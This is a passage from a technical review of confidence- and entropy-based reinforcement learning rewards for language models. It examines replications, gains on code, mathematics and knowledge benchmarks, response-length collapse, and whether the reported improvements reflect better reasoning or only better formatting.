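Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest replication in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, using self-certainty as a baseline for their own reward. They used the same training software as Zhao and colleagues, again with one pass through MATH, and a KL coefficient of 0.01. Qwen2.5-3B went from 9.6% to 14.9% on LiveCodeBench and from 24.4% to 38.7% on CRUXEval-O. Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.0% to 19.8% on LiveCodeBench and from 17.4% to 57.2% on CRUXEval-O. All four results are close to those of Zhao and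 colleagues.

The GRPO results were less consistent. Qwen2.5-7B trained with correct answers scored 7.4% on LiveCodeBench, which tests writing code, in this replication, but 20.0% in the original study. Its scores on CRUXEval-O, which tests following code, were almost the same in the two studies, at 55.5% and 53.8%. One difference between the training recipes was the maximum response length, 1,024 tokens in the replication and 3,072 in the original. Self-certainty's large lead over GRPO in the replication may therefore be due more to that particular GRPO run than to the difference between the rewards.

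Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, obtained much less favourable results for self-certainty. They too were testing their own method, and for comparison they trained six models on MATH with several existing rewards. The table shows the models' LiveCodeBench scores in percent.

| Starting model | Before | Self-certainty | Token entropy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 10.9 | 9.1 | 13.9 |
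| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.8 | 12.0 | 16.5 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 4.5 | 9.9 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 11.0 | 22.4 | 25.6 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.4 | 27.2 | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 9.9 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 9.6 |

On Qwen2.5-3B, the model behind the original headline result, self-certainty training added ten solved problems and GRPO added 42. GRPO beat self-certainty on all five Qwen models, and the gain on Llama disappeared. Surprisingly, the token entropy reward also beat self-certainty on five of the six models, though it had been less stable in mathematics.

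In these experiments, self-certainty compared more favorably with GRPO on CRUXEval-O. It scored nine points higher on Qwen2.5-7B (54.1% to 45.1%) and one or two points higher on the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3. It scored lower on the other three models, including by 17 points on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

Longer training may partly explain the weaker results. Zhang and colleagues trained on MATH for 170 to 220 updates of 128 problems, about three to four passes through the data, and report that their self-certainty and entropy runs collapsed. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, saw a similar collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH for 340 updates. With self-certainty as the only reward, the model's responses shrank to templates of about 100 tokens, and its GSM8K accuracy eventually fell to zero. A model in that state is unlikely to write good programs. But Zhang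 and colleagues also used a different prompt and sampled test responses at a temperature of 0.8 instead of always taking the most probable token, and these differences may also have contributed to the weaker results.

They also trained two of the models on OpenRS, a third set of mathematics problems, but the LiveCodeBench scores from those runs are hard to use because they seem to come from a smaller set of problems than the starting scores printed beside them. Nearly all the scores from these runs are multiples of 0.25, which a test of 1,055 problems would not produce.

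### Better reasoning or better formatting?

Zhao and colleagues argue that self-certainty improves reasoning in general because it rewards the whole response, not just the final answer, so the model learns a way of working that it can apply to other tasks. As evidence, they show that Qwen2.5-3B trained on MATH with self-certainty tends to write a plan in ordinary language before the program, while the GRPO model usually writes the program straight away. On CRUXEval-O, the prompt asks for the reasoning inside a JSON block, and the self-certainty model often reasons freely before filling it in. Working through a function step by step should help the model predict its output, and the gains on CRUXEval-O are also the least sensitive to the KL penalty.

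The alternative is that the models could already program to some extent, and training mainly taught them to return an answer that the grading software could use. The starting scores strongly support this explanation. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 2.6% of LiveCodeBench problems, while the smaller 3B model solved 9.3%. The 7B model is very unlikely to be worse at programming than a model from the same family with less than half as many parameters. Even before training, the 7B model tended to go on to an unrelated problem, which could easily cause software looking for a single program to misread its response.

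An increase in usable responses could account for all of the 3B and 7B models' gains. A model's score is the share of its responses that contain a usable program, multiplied by the accuracy of those programs. If training made every response usable and left the accuracy unchanged, the 3B model's rise from 9.3% to 15.3% would mean that 61% of its responses were usable at the start. For the 7B model, the figure would be 14%. Neither figure is implausible for a base model answering chat-style prompts, especially as the 1.5B model started at exactly zero on both benchmarks.

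The paper's sample responses show this kind of failure. Some LiveCodeBench prompts end with a code block that contains only the comment "YOUR CODE HERE". On a problem about loading boxes onto trucks, the 3B model copied that block back before training and again after 10 and 20 updates. After 30 updates it wrote a plan and a faulty program, and after 40 a correct one. The two explanations are hard to separate in this case because the plan and the first real program appeared together, and planning in words may be what stops the model from copying the placeholder.

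The GRPO model had the same problem. On an easy question about swapping three cards, it returned the empty placeholder, and on another question it refused to help. On a question about counting elderly passengers, it wrote the same code as the self-certainty model, but without the plan that model had included. The researchers chose these few examples themselves, but the examples suggest that GRPO failed to improve on LiveCodeBench partly because the model did not always answer. In a CRUXEval-O example, both models worked out that a function returned an empty string. The self-certainty model entered two quotation marks, as Python requires, but the GRPO model left the field blank.

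Zhao and colleagues also tracked how responses changed during training, but only on ten LiveCodeBench questions and only for the model trained on Codeforces problems. At first, invalid code became rarer and accuracy rose. Later, more responses included explicit reasoning before the code. If reasoning were the main cause of the improvement, it should have spread first. In the model trained on MATH, accuracy on LiveCodeBench began to rise after accuracy on MATH500 and was still rising when MATH500 had levelled off. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as mathematical skill providing a foundation for coding, but a slow change in response format would produce the same curve.

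The subject of the training problems seems to matter little. After training on Codeforces problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench and 41.1% on CRUXEval-O, about the same as after training on MATH. In the replication by Wen and colleagues, the LiveCodeBench score was 11.5% after training on programming problems and 14.9% after training on mathematics. The training recipes also differed in other ways, and Jin and colleagues have since studied training on code under tighter controls. Still, if rewarding self-certainty taught the model either mathematics or programming, one would expect the choice of subject to affect the scores.

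A model can also improve in mathematics without improving in code, or the reverse, which is a problem for the idea that one gain leads to the other. OLMo-2 improved in mathematics but not in code. Zhang and colleagues saw the opposite when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,000 mathematics problems. With self-certainty as the reward, its MATH500 accuracy fell from 71.2% to 68.4%, while its LiveCodeBench score rose from 11.0% to 25.9%. When rewarded for correct answers instead, it reached 83.6% on MATH500 but only 18.6% on LiveCodeBench.

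Formatting may not explain all of the improvement. Qwen2.5-14B started at 22.0% on LiveCodeBench, so it must often have produced usable programs before training, and it still gained eight points. But GRPO gave it almost the same gain, so the improvement was not specific to confidence rewards. Qwen3-14B started at 35.8% on LiveCodeBench and gained nothing, even though its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 48.0% to 86.4%.

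Two fairly easy checks would help settle the question: reporting the share of usable programs across all 1,055 problems, along with the accuracy of those programs alone, and trying to improve the untrained model's score without changing its weights. Chandak and colleagues argue that published gains from reinforcement learning should at least exceed what a few worked examples in the prompt can achieve without training. Zhao and colleagues used the same chat-style prompt for LiveCodeBench before and after training. This treats both versions of the model equally, but it counts any improvement in handling the prompt as an improvement in code.

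## What happens when the model is trained on code itself?

Rewarding a model for confidence in the programs it writes has produced modest gains in short training runs. In most longer runs, the gains fade and the model reasons much less. Jin and colleagues ran the most detailed study, which found one striking exception to this pattern, though many of the differences it reports are too small to mean much.

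### Many texts for the same program

A confidence reward scores each response separately, so it splits the credit for a correct program among all the ways of writing it. One version might sum a list with a loop, another with Python's built-in `sum()`, and a third with the same loop but different variable names.

Suppose a model writes two correct programs with probability 0.3 each and a wrong one with probability 0.4, so it is right 60% of the time. Sharpening with an exponent of 3 turns these probabilities into 0.027, 0.027 and 0.064 before rescaling, and the correct share drops to 0.054/0.118, or about 46%. With an exponent of 7, it drops to 21%. If the reward could treat the two correct programs as one answer with probability 0.6, an exponent of 3 would instead raise accuracy to 77%. Majority voting groups matching numerical answers in this way, but Jin and colleagues left it out of their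 study because it is hard to tell whether two programs are equivalent without running them.

Averaging entropy over tokens adds another difficulty. A model may be evenly split between "i" and "index" as a variable name, which makes no difference to the program, or between "<" and "<=" in a loop condition, which can decide whether the program works. Either choice has an entropy of 0.69 nats and adds only about 0.002 to the average over a 300-token program. If that average is 0.1, the model can lower it by 0.009 just by adding 30 completely predictable tokens. Adding boilerplate therefore raises the reward more than settling the loop condition does.

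### Four confidence rewards against GRPO

Jin and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning samples. It wrote long chains of reasoning before any reinforcement learning. The training set had 6,753 programming contest problems, plus extra test cases that only GRPO needed. Each update covered 64 problems with 16 responses to each, so one pass through the data took about 105 updates. Responses could be up to 8,192 tokens long, and there was no KL penalty.

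The main test was 279 LiveCodeBench problems published between August 2024 and February 2025, which the paper calls v5. The paper's "v6" contains only problems from February to May 2025. Zhao and colleagues used all 1,055 problems in the v6 release, so the two studies' scores are not comparable. The table gives v5 accuracy in percent.

| Reward | Highest score | At update | Final score | At update |
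|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 16.6 | 30 | 13.9 | 160 |
| Self-certainty | 15.2 | 50 | 9.3 | 200 |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.1 | 50 | 13.9 | 170 |
| Probability disparity | 15.0 | 40 | 13.3 | 150 |
| GRPO | – | – | 15.4 | 100 |

If a model answers each of the 279 problems once, a score of 15% has a standard error of √(0.15 × 0.85 / 279), or 2.1 percentage points. These scores average four answers per problem, which probably brings the error slightly below two points. Two independent scores would then have to differ by about five points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Somewhat smaller differences can be meaningful here because all the models attempt the same problems, but a difference of less than three points is very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

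By this standard, the token entropy reward's early lead over GRPO is meaningless. It amounts to three problems, and choosing the best of many checkpoints exaggerates it. Self-certainty's decline of 5.9 points, or 16 problems, is large enough to take seriously. The other three rewards finished only 1.5 to 2.1 points below GRPO, so their final scores alone do not show that they are worse.

Other measurements do suggest a gap between GRPO and the entropy rewards. When Jin and colleagues allowed responses of up to 16,000 tokens in testing, GRPO scored 17.9% at update 80, against 14.7% for trajectory entropy and 14.0% for token entropy. GRPO also solved 30.8% of problems at least once in eight attempts, against 26.9% and 26.5%. But the paper's text does not include the model's score before training, so the size of the early gain is unclear for all of the rewards.

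The effect on mathematics was mixed. Between updates 80 and 105, the number of AIME 2024 problems that the probability-disparity model solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 23 to 18 out of 30. Over the same period, the GRPO model's majority vote went from 23 correct answers to 24. Jin and colleagues take this increase as evidence that GRPO's training on code transfers to mathematics, but it is a single problem, and the average accuracy of single responses stayed about the same.

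### Shrinking responses

Responses averaged about 7,300 tokens at update 10. By update 100, they averaged between 731 and 1,049 tokens under the four confidence rewards and about 5,300 under GRPO. The paper's measure of reasoning-related tokens fell from 12.5 to between 4.2 and 5.3 under the confidence rewards, but only to 11.4 under GRPO. Repetition also became more common under all four confidence rewards.

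The shortening may explain the early gains as well as the later losses. An average of 7,300 tokens is so close to the limit of 8,192 that many responses must have been cut off before the model finished its program. If the finished responses averaged 4,000 tokens, for example, nearly four in five responses would have been cut off. An unfinished program fails its tests, so a reward that shortens responses can raise accuracy at first without making the model better at programming. A higher limit helped models early in training but stopped helping the confidence-trained models once their responses were short, which fits this explanation.

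*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) suggests why these rewards would remove reasoning in particular. It measured token entropy in the same 1.5B model's responses on LiveCodeBench and found that entropy was higher at pivotal tokens, which connect steps of an argument, and where the model reflected on its own work. This supports the concern of Xiong and colleagues that rewarding low entropy discourages self-checking.

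The study by Jin and colleagues is less consistent about what happens after that. Its main text describes responses shrinking under all four rewards, but its appendix lists final lengths of about 8,000 to 8,180 tokens, nearly the maximum, for the default runs with token entropy, trajectory entropy and probability disparity. Only self-certainty ended with short responses, of about 600 tokens.

Both accounts can be right if responses first shrank and then grew. The main text gives lengths at update 100, and the appendix gives them at updates 150 to 170. Trajectory entropy was around 0.1 at update 105 and close to zero at the end, which also suggests a second change between those points. A model that has learned to write a short program can still raise its average confidence by repeating predictable text up to the length limit. This need not lower its accuracy if the grading software can still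 find the program. That would explain how these three models kept scores of 13% to 14% with degenerate responses, but Jin and colleagues do not describe responses shrinking and then growing.

### The weakening link between confidence and correctness

Jin and colleagues tested whether correct programs still received higher confidence scores than wrong ones. They sampled eight responses per problem from the models at update 105 and calculated the rank-biserial correlation, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, minus the probability that it has lower confidence. A value of 1 means that the correct response always has higher confidence, and 0 means that it is equally likely to have higher or lower confidence.

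The correlation was weaker in all four confidence-trained models than in the GRPO model, whichever of the four confidence measures they used. Training had raised the scores of both correct and wrong programs, so the two groups overlapped more and the reward became less informative as it rose.

In mathematics, Zhao and colleagues found the opposite: self-certainty separated right from wrong answers better after self-certainty training than after GRPO. The conflicting results may come from the difference in subject or in training recipe, since their standard recipe included a KL penalty and started from a base model without long reasoning. Both groups compared their models with one trained by GRPO, so part of the difference on code could come from GRPO strengthening the link between confidence and correctness, not only from confidence rewards weakening it.

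### Changing the training settings

Jin and colleagues also varied the number of responses per problem, the sampling temperature, the KL penalty and the number of optimizer passes over each batch of responses. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. The defaults were 16 responses, a temperature of 1.0, no KL penalty and one pass. The table shows the final accuracy of each run, in percent.

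| Setting | Self-certainty | Token entropy | Trajectory entropy | Probability disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 9.3 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.3 |
| 12 responses | 14.2 | 12.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 8 responses | 14.6 | 13.1 | 14.1 | 13.4 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 | 13.4 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 12.1 | 11.8 |
| KL coefficient 0.005 | 13.0 | 12.7 | 14.2 | 14.1 |
| Three passes per batch | 9.2 | 8.3 | 13.2 | 14.2 |

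Self-certainty's final scores were far better with 8 or 12 responses per problem than with the default 16, but they are hard to compare because the runs with fewer responses stopped after 70 to 80 updates and the default run continued to 200. Response length gives a fairer comparison. It still averaged 3,000 to 3,200 tokens when the shorter runs stopped, but had fallen below 1,000 by update 90 in the default run. Sampling fewer responses seems to slow the decline, as He and colleagues found for majority voting in mathematics.

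The KL penalty helped somewhat. With self-certainty, the model still scored 13.0% after 80 updates, but its responses had already shortened to about 1,460 tokens. With trajectory entropy and probability disparity, the penalty prevented the maximum-length responses, and final scores were slightly better, though the differences are within the noise.

Jin and colleagues recommend a high temperature with these rewards, but their results give little support for that advice. A temperature of 1.2 led to a lower final score than 0.8 with every reward. Its peak score was slightly higher for self-certainty and trajectory entropy, lower for token entropy, and the same for probability disparity. Across all the settings, the reported peaks lie between 14.8% and 16.6%, a range of about five problems. No setting had a clearly better peak, so when training stops matters more than which setting is used.

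Extra passes over each batch produced the largest contrast with GRPO. More optimization helped when the reward measured correctness, but did severe damage with two of the confidence rewards. Three passes, together with a much looser clipping limit, raised GRPO's final score from 15.4% to 17.7%. With the token entropy reward and three passes, the score peaked at 15.8% at update 20 and ended at 8.3%, the lowest of any run in the table.

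### Training on the test problems

Confidence rewards need no test cases, so a developer could train a model directly on the problems it has to solve. Jin and colleagues tried this with the 279 problems of v5. They report training for three epochs, or passes through the data, which would be only about 13 updates at the stated batch size of 64 problems. But their results extend to the 136th update, which would take about 31 passes.

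The models deteriorated more slowly than in the main experiment, and response length did not collapse until around update 70. But with self-certainty as the reward, accuracy fell from 16% to 10% on v5, the problems the model had trained on. With token entropy, accuracy stayed at about 14%. Probability disparity led to severe repetition, with a repetition ratio of 0.18 compared with less than 0.05 for the other rewards. The models also got worse on the newer v6 problems.

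This partly agrees with He and colleagues' mathematics experiments, because 279 problems falls between the training-set sizes at which majority voting stayed stable and those at which it collapsed. Trajectory entropy looked promising at update 50, when the model solved 24 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (80%) at least once in 32 attempts. That was only one more than the probability-disparity model had solved at update 80 of the main experiment.

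### The exception on Qwen3-4B

The results for Qwen3-4B do not neatly fit the conclusion in the study's abstract that certainty-based methods "yield early gains but inevitably collapse". Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and two other configurations for about 105 updates, and included a random reward as a control for two of the three. The table gives v5 accuracy in percent.

| Starting model | GRPO | Best confidence reward | Random reward |
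|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 16,000-token limit | 18.5 | 14.5 (probability disparity) | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, 16,000-token limit | 34.6 | 41.5 (self-certainty) | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, 8,192-token limit | 22.1 | 17.1 (probability disparity) | 15.5 |

On Qwen3-4B, self-certainty scored 6.9 points higher than GRPO, a difference of 19 problems. Token entropy also beat GRPO, scoring 37.3%. Self-certainty took the lead early and kept it until the end of training. At this level of accuracy, the standard error of a single score is up to 2.9 points, so the lead is probably real, although it comes from one run. Trajectory entropy fell toward zero, as it did elsewhere, but accuracy did not collapse.

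Self-certainty lost its lead on the newer v6 problems, scoring 26.3% against 26.5% for GRPO. GRPO was also slightly ahead on both AIME sets. Pretraining may explain the different results on v5 and v6. Alibaba released Qwen3 in the spring of 2025, so its training data could include solutions to many v5 problems but to few of the v6 ones, and the confidence reward may have favoured memorized solutions. This is only a guess, and the lead on v5 could also be due to chance.

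Jin and colleagues suggest that confidence rewards work once a model has enough capacity. Size alone cannot explain the result, because GRPO was well ahead on the 7B model. Qwen3-4B was much more accurate than the other two models, so it had more correct programs to sharpen toward. Its reasoning may also have often run past the token limit, in which case shorter responses would help it for the reason described above. A random reward would have been an especially useful control for this model, but the group did not run one.

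On the other two models, the random reward, which contained no information, did about as well as the confidence rewards. With the 1.5B model, it beat all four confidence rewards on AIME, scoring 27.5% on the 2024 problems. On v5, it was 0.7 points ahead of the best confidence reward with the 1.5B model and 1.6 points behind with the 7B model, though the 7B scores came from tests with different length limits. Both differences are within the noise.

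### Shorter runs with better results

In their Intuitor-Code experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 3,200 Codeforces problems, and it improved on LiveCodeBench. The model saw each problem only once over 50 updates, and the group sampled 14 responses per problem. They used more cautious settings than in their mathematics runs, lowering the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ and doubling the KL coefficient to 0.01.

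In the default runs of Jin and colleagues, accuracy peaked between updates 30 and 50, so Zhao and colleagues may have stopped before the decline. The update counts are only roughly comparable, though, because Zhao and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high. The KL penalty probably mattered too. Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on the same Codeforces problems with test results as the reward, so their experiment cannot show how self-certainty compares with GRPO on code.

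Zhao and colleagues also found that explanations before the code became more common during training, whereas Jin and colleagues found that the reasoning shrank. The starting models can explain this difference. Qwen2.5-3B was a base model that often failed to return valid code, and writing a short plan first may make the program more predictable. The distilled model already wrote thousands of tokens of exploratory reasoning, much of it uncertain, and could raise its average confidence by leaving that reasoning out.

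Agarwal and colleagues tested entropy rewards on a larger set of 25,000 programming problems. They started from Eurus-2-7B-SFT, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on examples of reasoning. Each update used 512 problems with four responses to each, so a full pass would take about 49 updates, but they again stopped each run early. The KL coefficient was 0.001. They tested the models on 180 LeetCode problems and on 511 LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to May 2024. The table gives accuracy in percent.

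| Training | LeetCode | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 18.4 |
| GRPO | 25.0 | 25.8 |
| RLOO with correctness rewards | 28.3 | 26.7 |
| Token entropy reward | 29.5 | 24.5 |
| Trajectory entropy reward | 31.1 | 21.7 |
| Direct entropy minimization | 28.3 | 17.2 |

The LiveCodeBench result for the token entropy reward is the best evidence that training on code with a confidence reward can work. The score rose by 6.1 points, or about 31 problems, which is more than three times the standard error of a single score and about 80% of GRPO's gain. The trajectory entropy reward gained about half as much. On LeetCode, both rewards scored higher than GRPO, and the paper claims on this basis that entropy rewards outperform GRPO there. But the claim is based on a difference of eight to eleven problems out of 180, the standard error is more than three points, and GRPO solved two fewer problems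 than the model did before training.

Minimizing entropy directly by gradient descent, without reinforcement learning, did not help on LiveCodeBench. The score fell slightly without a KL penalty and fell to 13.7% in one version with a penalty. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this is because LiveCodeBench contains newer problems, unlike those the model saw in pretraining. This can be only part of the reason, since the reinforcement-learning runs improved on the same problems.

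*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports that the ten-step method of Gao and colleagues led to gains in logic and coding as well as mathematics. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on data without the test problems, to rule out contamination.

### Reducing entropy without training

Agarwal and colleagues also reduced entropy while the model was generating its response, without changing its weights. Before each token is drawn, their method, EM-INF, adjusts the model's scores for all the tokens by gradient descent to lower the entropy of the resulting distribution. It usually takes 5 to 15 steps and stops at a minimum entropy so that some randomness remains. The token is then drawn as usual. The most likely token always stays the most likely, but less likely ones can change order.

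The effect is similar to lowering the temperature, and the group tested a simpler version that adjusts the temperature at each step. Each response starts from the same unchanged model, so neither version can cause the gradual collapse that can happen in a training run. Good results with EM-INF are therefore little evidence that entropy would be a safe reward.

On LeetCode, EM-INF raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 47.2% to 51.7%, a gain of eight problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 10.6% to 14.4% with EM-INF and to 17.2% with the temperature method. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved one problem with or without EM-INF.

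The most widely advertised result comes from SciCode, a benchmark of programming tasks written by scientists. Its test set has 65 main problems, divided into 288 subproblems. With background information in the prompt, EM-INF raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on the main problems from 4.6% to 10.7%, above the 9.2% of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Qwen model went from solving three problems to seven, while GPT-4o solved six and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved eight. On the subproblems, the Qwen model improved from 25.4% to 27.1%, still far behind GPT-4o's 35.4%. The claim that it can match such models therefore depends on its solving one more of the harder main problems than GPT-4o.

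### Repositories and software agents

All of these experiments used short, self-contained programs. Professional software work involves changing several files in an existing repository, and developers increasingly give such work to agents, which are models that can read files, run commands and revise their code over many steps. Good tests for this work often don't exist or take a lot of computing to run, so a reward that doesn't need tests would be especially useful. Jin and colleagues give this as a reason to study confidence rewards, but they left repository-level tasks and agents to future research. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Agarwal and colleagues trained on such tasks.

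Other research on software tasks has used different rewards. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers published between 2018 and 2025 and sorts their rewards into five types: the results of running the code, test coverage, similarity to a reference solution, success in retrieving relevant code, and learned or human preferences. A model's confidence in its own output is not among them. Most of the systems it describes for resolving issues in a repository use test results, but SWE-RL uses similarity to a reference.

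The reward in the survey most similar to a confidence reward is the one used by RLCoder, a system for completing partly written code. It is higher when a retrieved piece of code makes the model assign more probability to the correct completion. The reward is based on the model's own probabilities, but calculating it still requires a completion known to be correct.

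## Do the gains reach medical and other knowledge questions?

Confidence rewards have mostly brought small gains on general knowledge questions. Where the gains were larger, much of the improvement came from better formatting. Few direct tests exist in medicine, and their results differ between models.

### Recalling a fact and deriving an answer

A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, so a model that goes wrong on one attempt may find the answer on another. But if a model never learned which enzyme a drug inhibits, more reasoning will not supply that fact. Sharpening will not supply it either, because it only moves probability among answers the model already produces. Many medical exam questions need both reasoning and recall, because the candidate has to work out the disease from the symptoms and then remember the treatment.

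Multiple-choice questions hide the difference, since a model can pick an option without knowing the answer. Suppose a model knows nothing about a set of four-option questions and gives one option a probability of 28% and the others 24% each, regardless of which is correct. Sharpening with an exponent of 15 raises the favoured option's probability to 77%. Accuracy stays at about 25%, even though the model is now fairly confident in its guesses.

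Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that self-certainty training assumes the model learned enough about the subject in earlier training, and that it can collapse otherwise. Missing information also matters when models are only prompted, not trained. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* used PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. Without the source text, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of most models, including Google's MedGemma 27B, which fell from 43.3% to 35.3%. With the text, majority voting raised the general-purpose Gemma-3 27B from 60.0% to 70.1%, but raised the medically trained MedGemma 27B by only 0.5 points. Agreement between answers seems to help most when a model has the facts but uses them unreliably.

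### Small gains after training on mathematics

Zhao and colleagues tested the models they had trained on mathematics on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions with up to ten answer options each, covering 14 subjects including health. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Starting model | Before | Self-certainty | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.7 | 31.0 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37.7 | 37.9 | 40.3 |
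| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 | 51.4 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5 | 58.3 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.7 | 61.3 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 34.0 | 35.8 | 36.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 29.5 | 29.1 | 29.6 |

The standard error of a score on the full benchmark is about 0.45 points, so the gains of 1.3 to 1.8 points are probably real, but the changes for Qwen2.5-3B and OLMo-2 are too small to distinguish from noise. The Qwen2.5-3B result also depended on the strength of the KL penalty. At the three other strengths tested, the model scored between 35.4% and 37.1% after training, below its starting score. Training with majority voting on the same mathematics problems brought it to 39.8%.

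These gains are much smaller than those on code, perhaps largely because of the prompt. For MMLU-Pro, Zhao and colleagues used the benchmark's own prompt instead of the chat-style one. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.7% on MMLU-Pro but zero on both code benchmarks, so training had fewer unusable answers to fix and less to add.

### Semantic entropy and general questions

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, trained on knowledge questions directly. Their method, EMPO, aims to lower semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers differ in meaning and ignores differences in wording. The software samples several responses to a question and groups those with equivalent final answers. If group j contains a share pⱼ of the responses, then

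semantic entropy = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

and each response in group j earns the reward pⱼ. Suppose that 12 responses fall into groups of six, four and two. The semantic entropy is 1.01 nats, and the rewards are 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. After GRPO's normalization, the advantages are about 0.89, −0.45 and −1.79. Majority voting would give 1 to the largest group and −1 to both of the others.

EMPO is therefore closer to a graded vote than to the confidence rewards. It does not use token probabilities, and for questions with free-form answers it needs a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge whether two answers match. Grouping matching answers avoids splitting credit among different wordings of the same answer. EMPO also skips questions whose semantic entropy is very high, because the most common answer is unreliable, or very low, because more training risks overconfidence.

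The training set had 18,000 questions from several subjects, including physics, economics and the social sciences. The group sampled 12 responses per question and used no KL penalty. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 32.1% to 50.1%, but that gain is best judged against the accuracy the model reaches with worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the 7B model's accuracy by subject group.

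| Method | STEM | Humanities | Social sciences | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.1 | 23.8 | 45.9 | 34.3 | 32.1 |
| Untrained, five worked examples | 45.7 | 36.3 | 59.1 | 49.4 | 46.8 |
| EMPO | 52.4 | 34.6 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| GRPO | 57.1 | 36.2 | 64.4 | 56.6 | 54.5 |

Five worked examples in the prompt gave the untrained model 14.7 of the 18 points. Most of EMPO's further gain was in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), where questions more often require a derivation. In the humanities, EMPO scored slightly below the prompted model. On Qwen2.5-14B, EMPO scored higher than the prompted model in every subject group, with the largest lead in STEM (61.4% to 51.9%). On Qwen2.5-3B, it averaged 34.1%, below the 35.3% from examples alone. The results don't include a separate score for health questions.

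Comparing the two studies makes the prompt's role even clearer. Using the benchmark's own prompt, Zhao and colleagues measured 49.7% for the same Qwen2.5-7B before any training, almost exactly EMPO's final score. For the 3B model, they measured 37.7% before training, which is higher than EMPO's final score. The evaluations may differ in other ways, but most of EMPO's reported gain seems achievable without changing the model's weights.

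### Entropy rewards on graduate-level science

GPQA has 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. As in most of their mathematics experiments, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained models on the test questions themselves, and they compared RENT, their token entropy method, with a format reward. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten samples.

| Starting model | Before | Format reward | Token entropy |
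|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.6 | 28.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 24.7 | 27.1 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 24.4 | 27.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.1 | 33.8 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 22.5 | 34.0 | 40.0 |

Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Five of the six models started below that, which suggests that unusable answers were a bigger problem than missing knowledge. The format reward produced at least half of the improvement on every model, and all of it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The entropy reward added five points beyond the format reward's gain on Llama and six on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

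Self-certainty did no better than random rewards in this test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 33.7% when trained with self-certainty, 34.2% with random rewards and 34.6% with majority voting. Self-certainty and random rewards differed by only about two questions. Token entropy reached 36.5%, about ten questions ahead of random rewards, which is a modest lead for a single training run.

### Confidence in the answer itself

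The option a model chooses has little effect on a reward averaged over the whole response, just as a single decisive symbol has little effect on the reward for a program. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence in the last few tokens of a response correlated most strongly with accuracy, so a reward focused on the answer might be more informative.

van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, used such a signal. Their method, RLSF, takes the ten most probable first tokens of a response and extends each one by always choosing the most probable next token. It then ranks the ten responses by probability disparity over the answer tokens only. These rankings serve as artificial preferences, either to train a reward model for reinforcement learning or to adjust the language model directly. The starting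 model stays frozen while the software builds the rankings.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Microsoft's small Phi-2 model improved from 54.5% to 61.1% with training. Picking the most confident of ten responses from the untrained model gave 58.9%, so selection alone achieved about two thirds of the gain. On easy school science questions, Google's Gemma 2 2B scored 97.0% before training and had almost no room to improve.

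Calibration changed more than accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence. Phi-2's ECE fell from 25.1 to 19.6 percentage points. On the science questions, Gemma's fell from 16.1 to 5.1 with reinforcement learning but rose to 18.8 with direct training on the same preferences. Training on confidence therefore need not make a model more overconfident, but the outcome depends heavily on how the signal is used.

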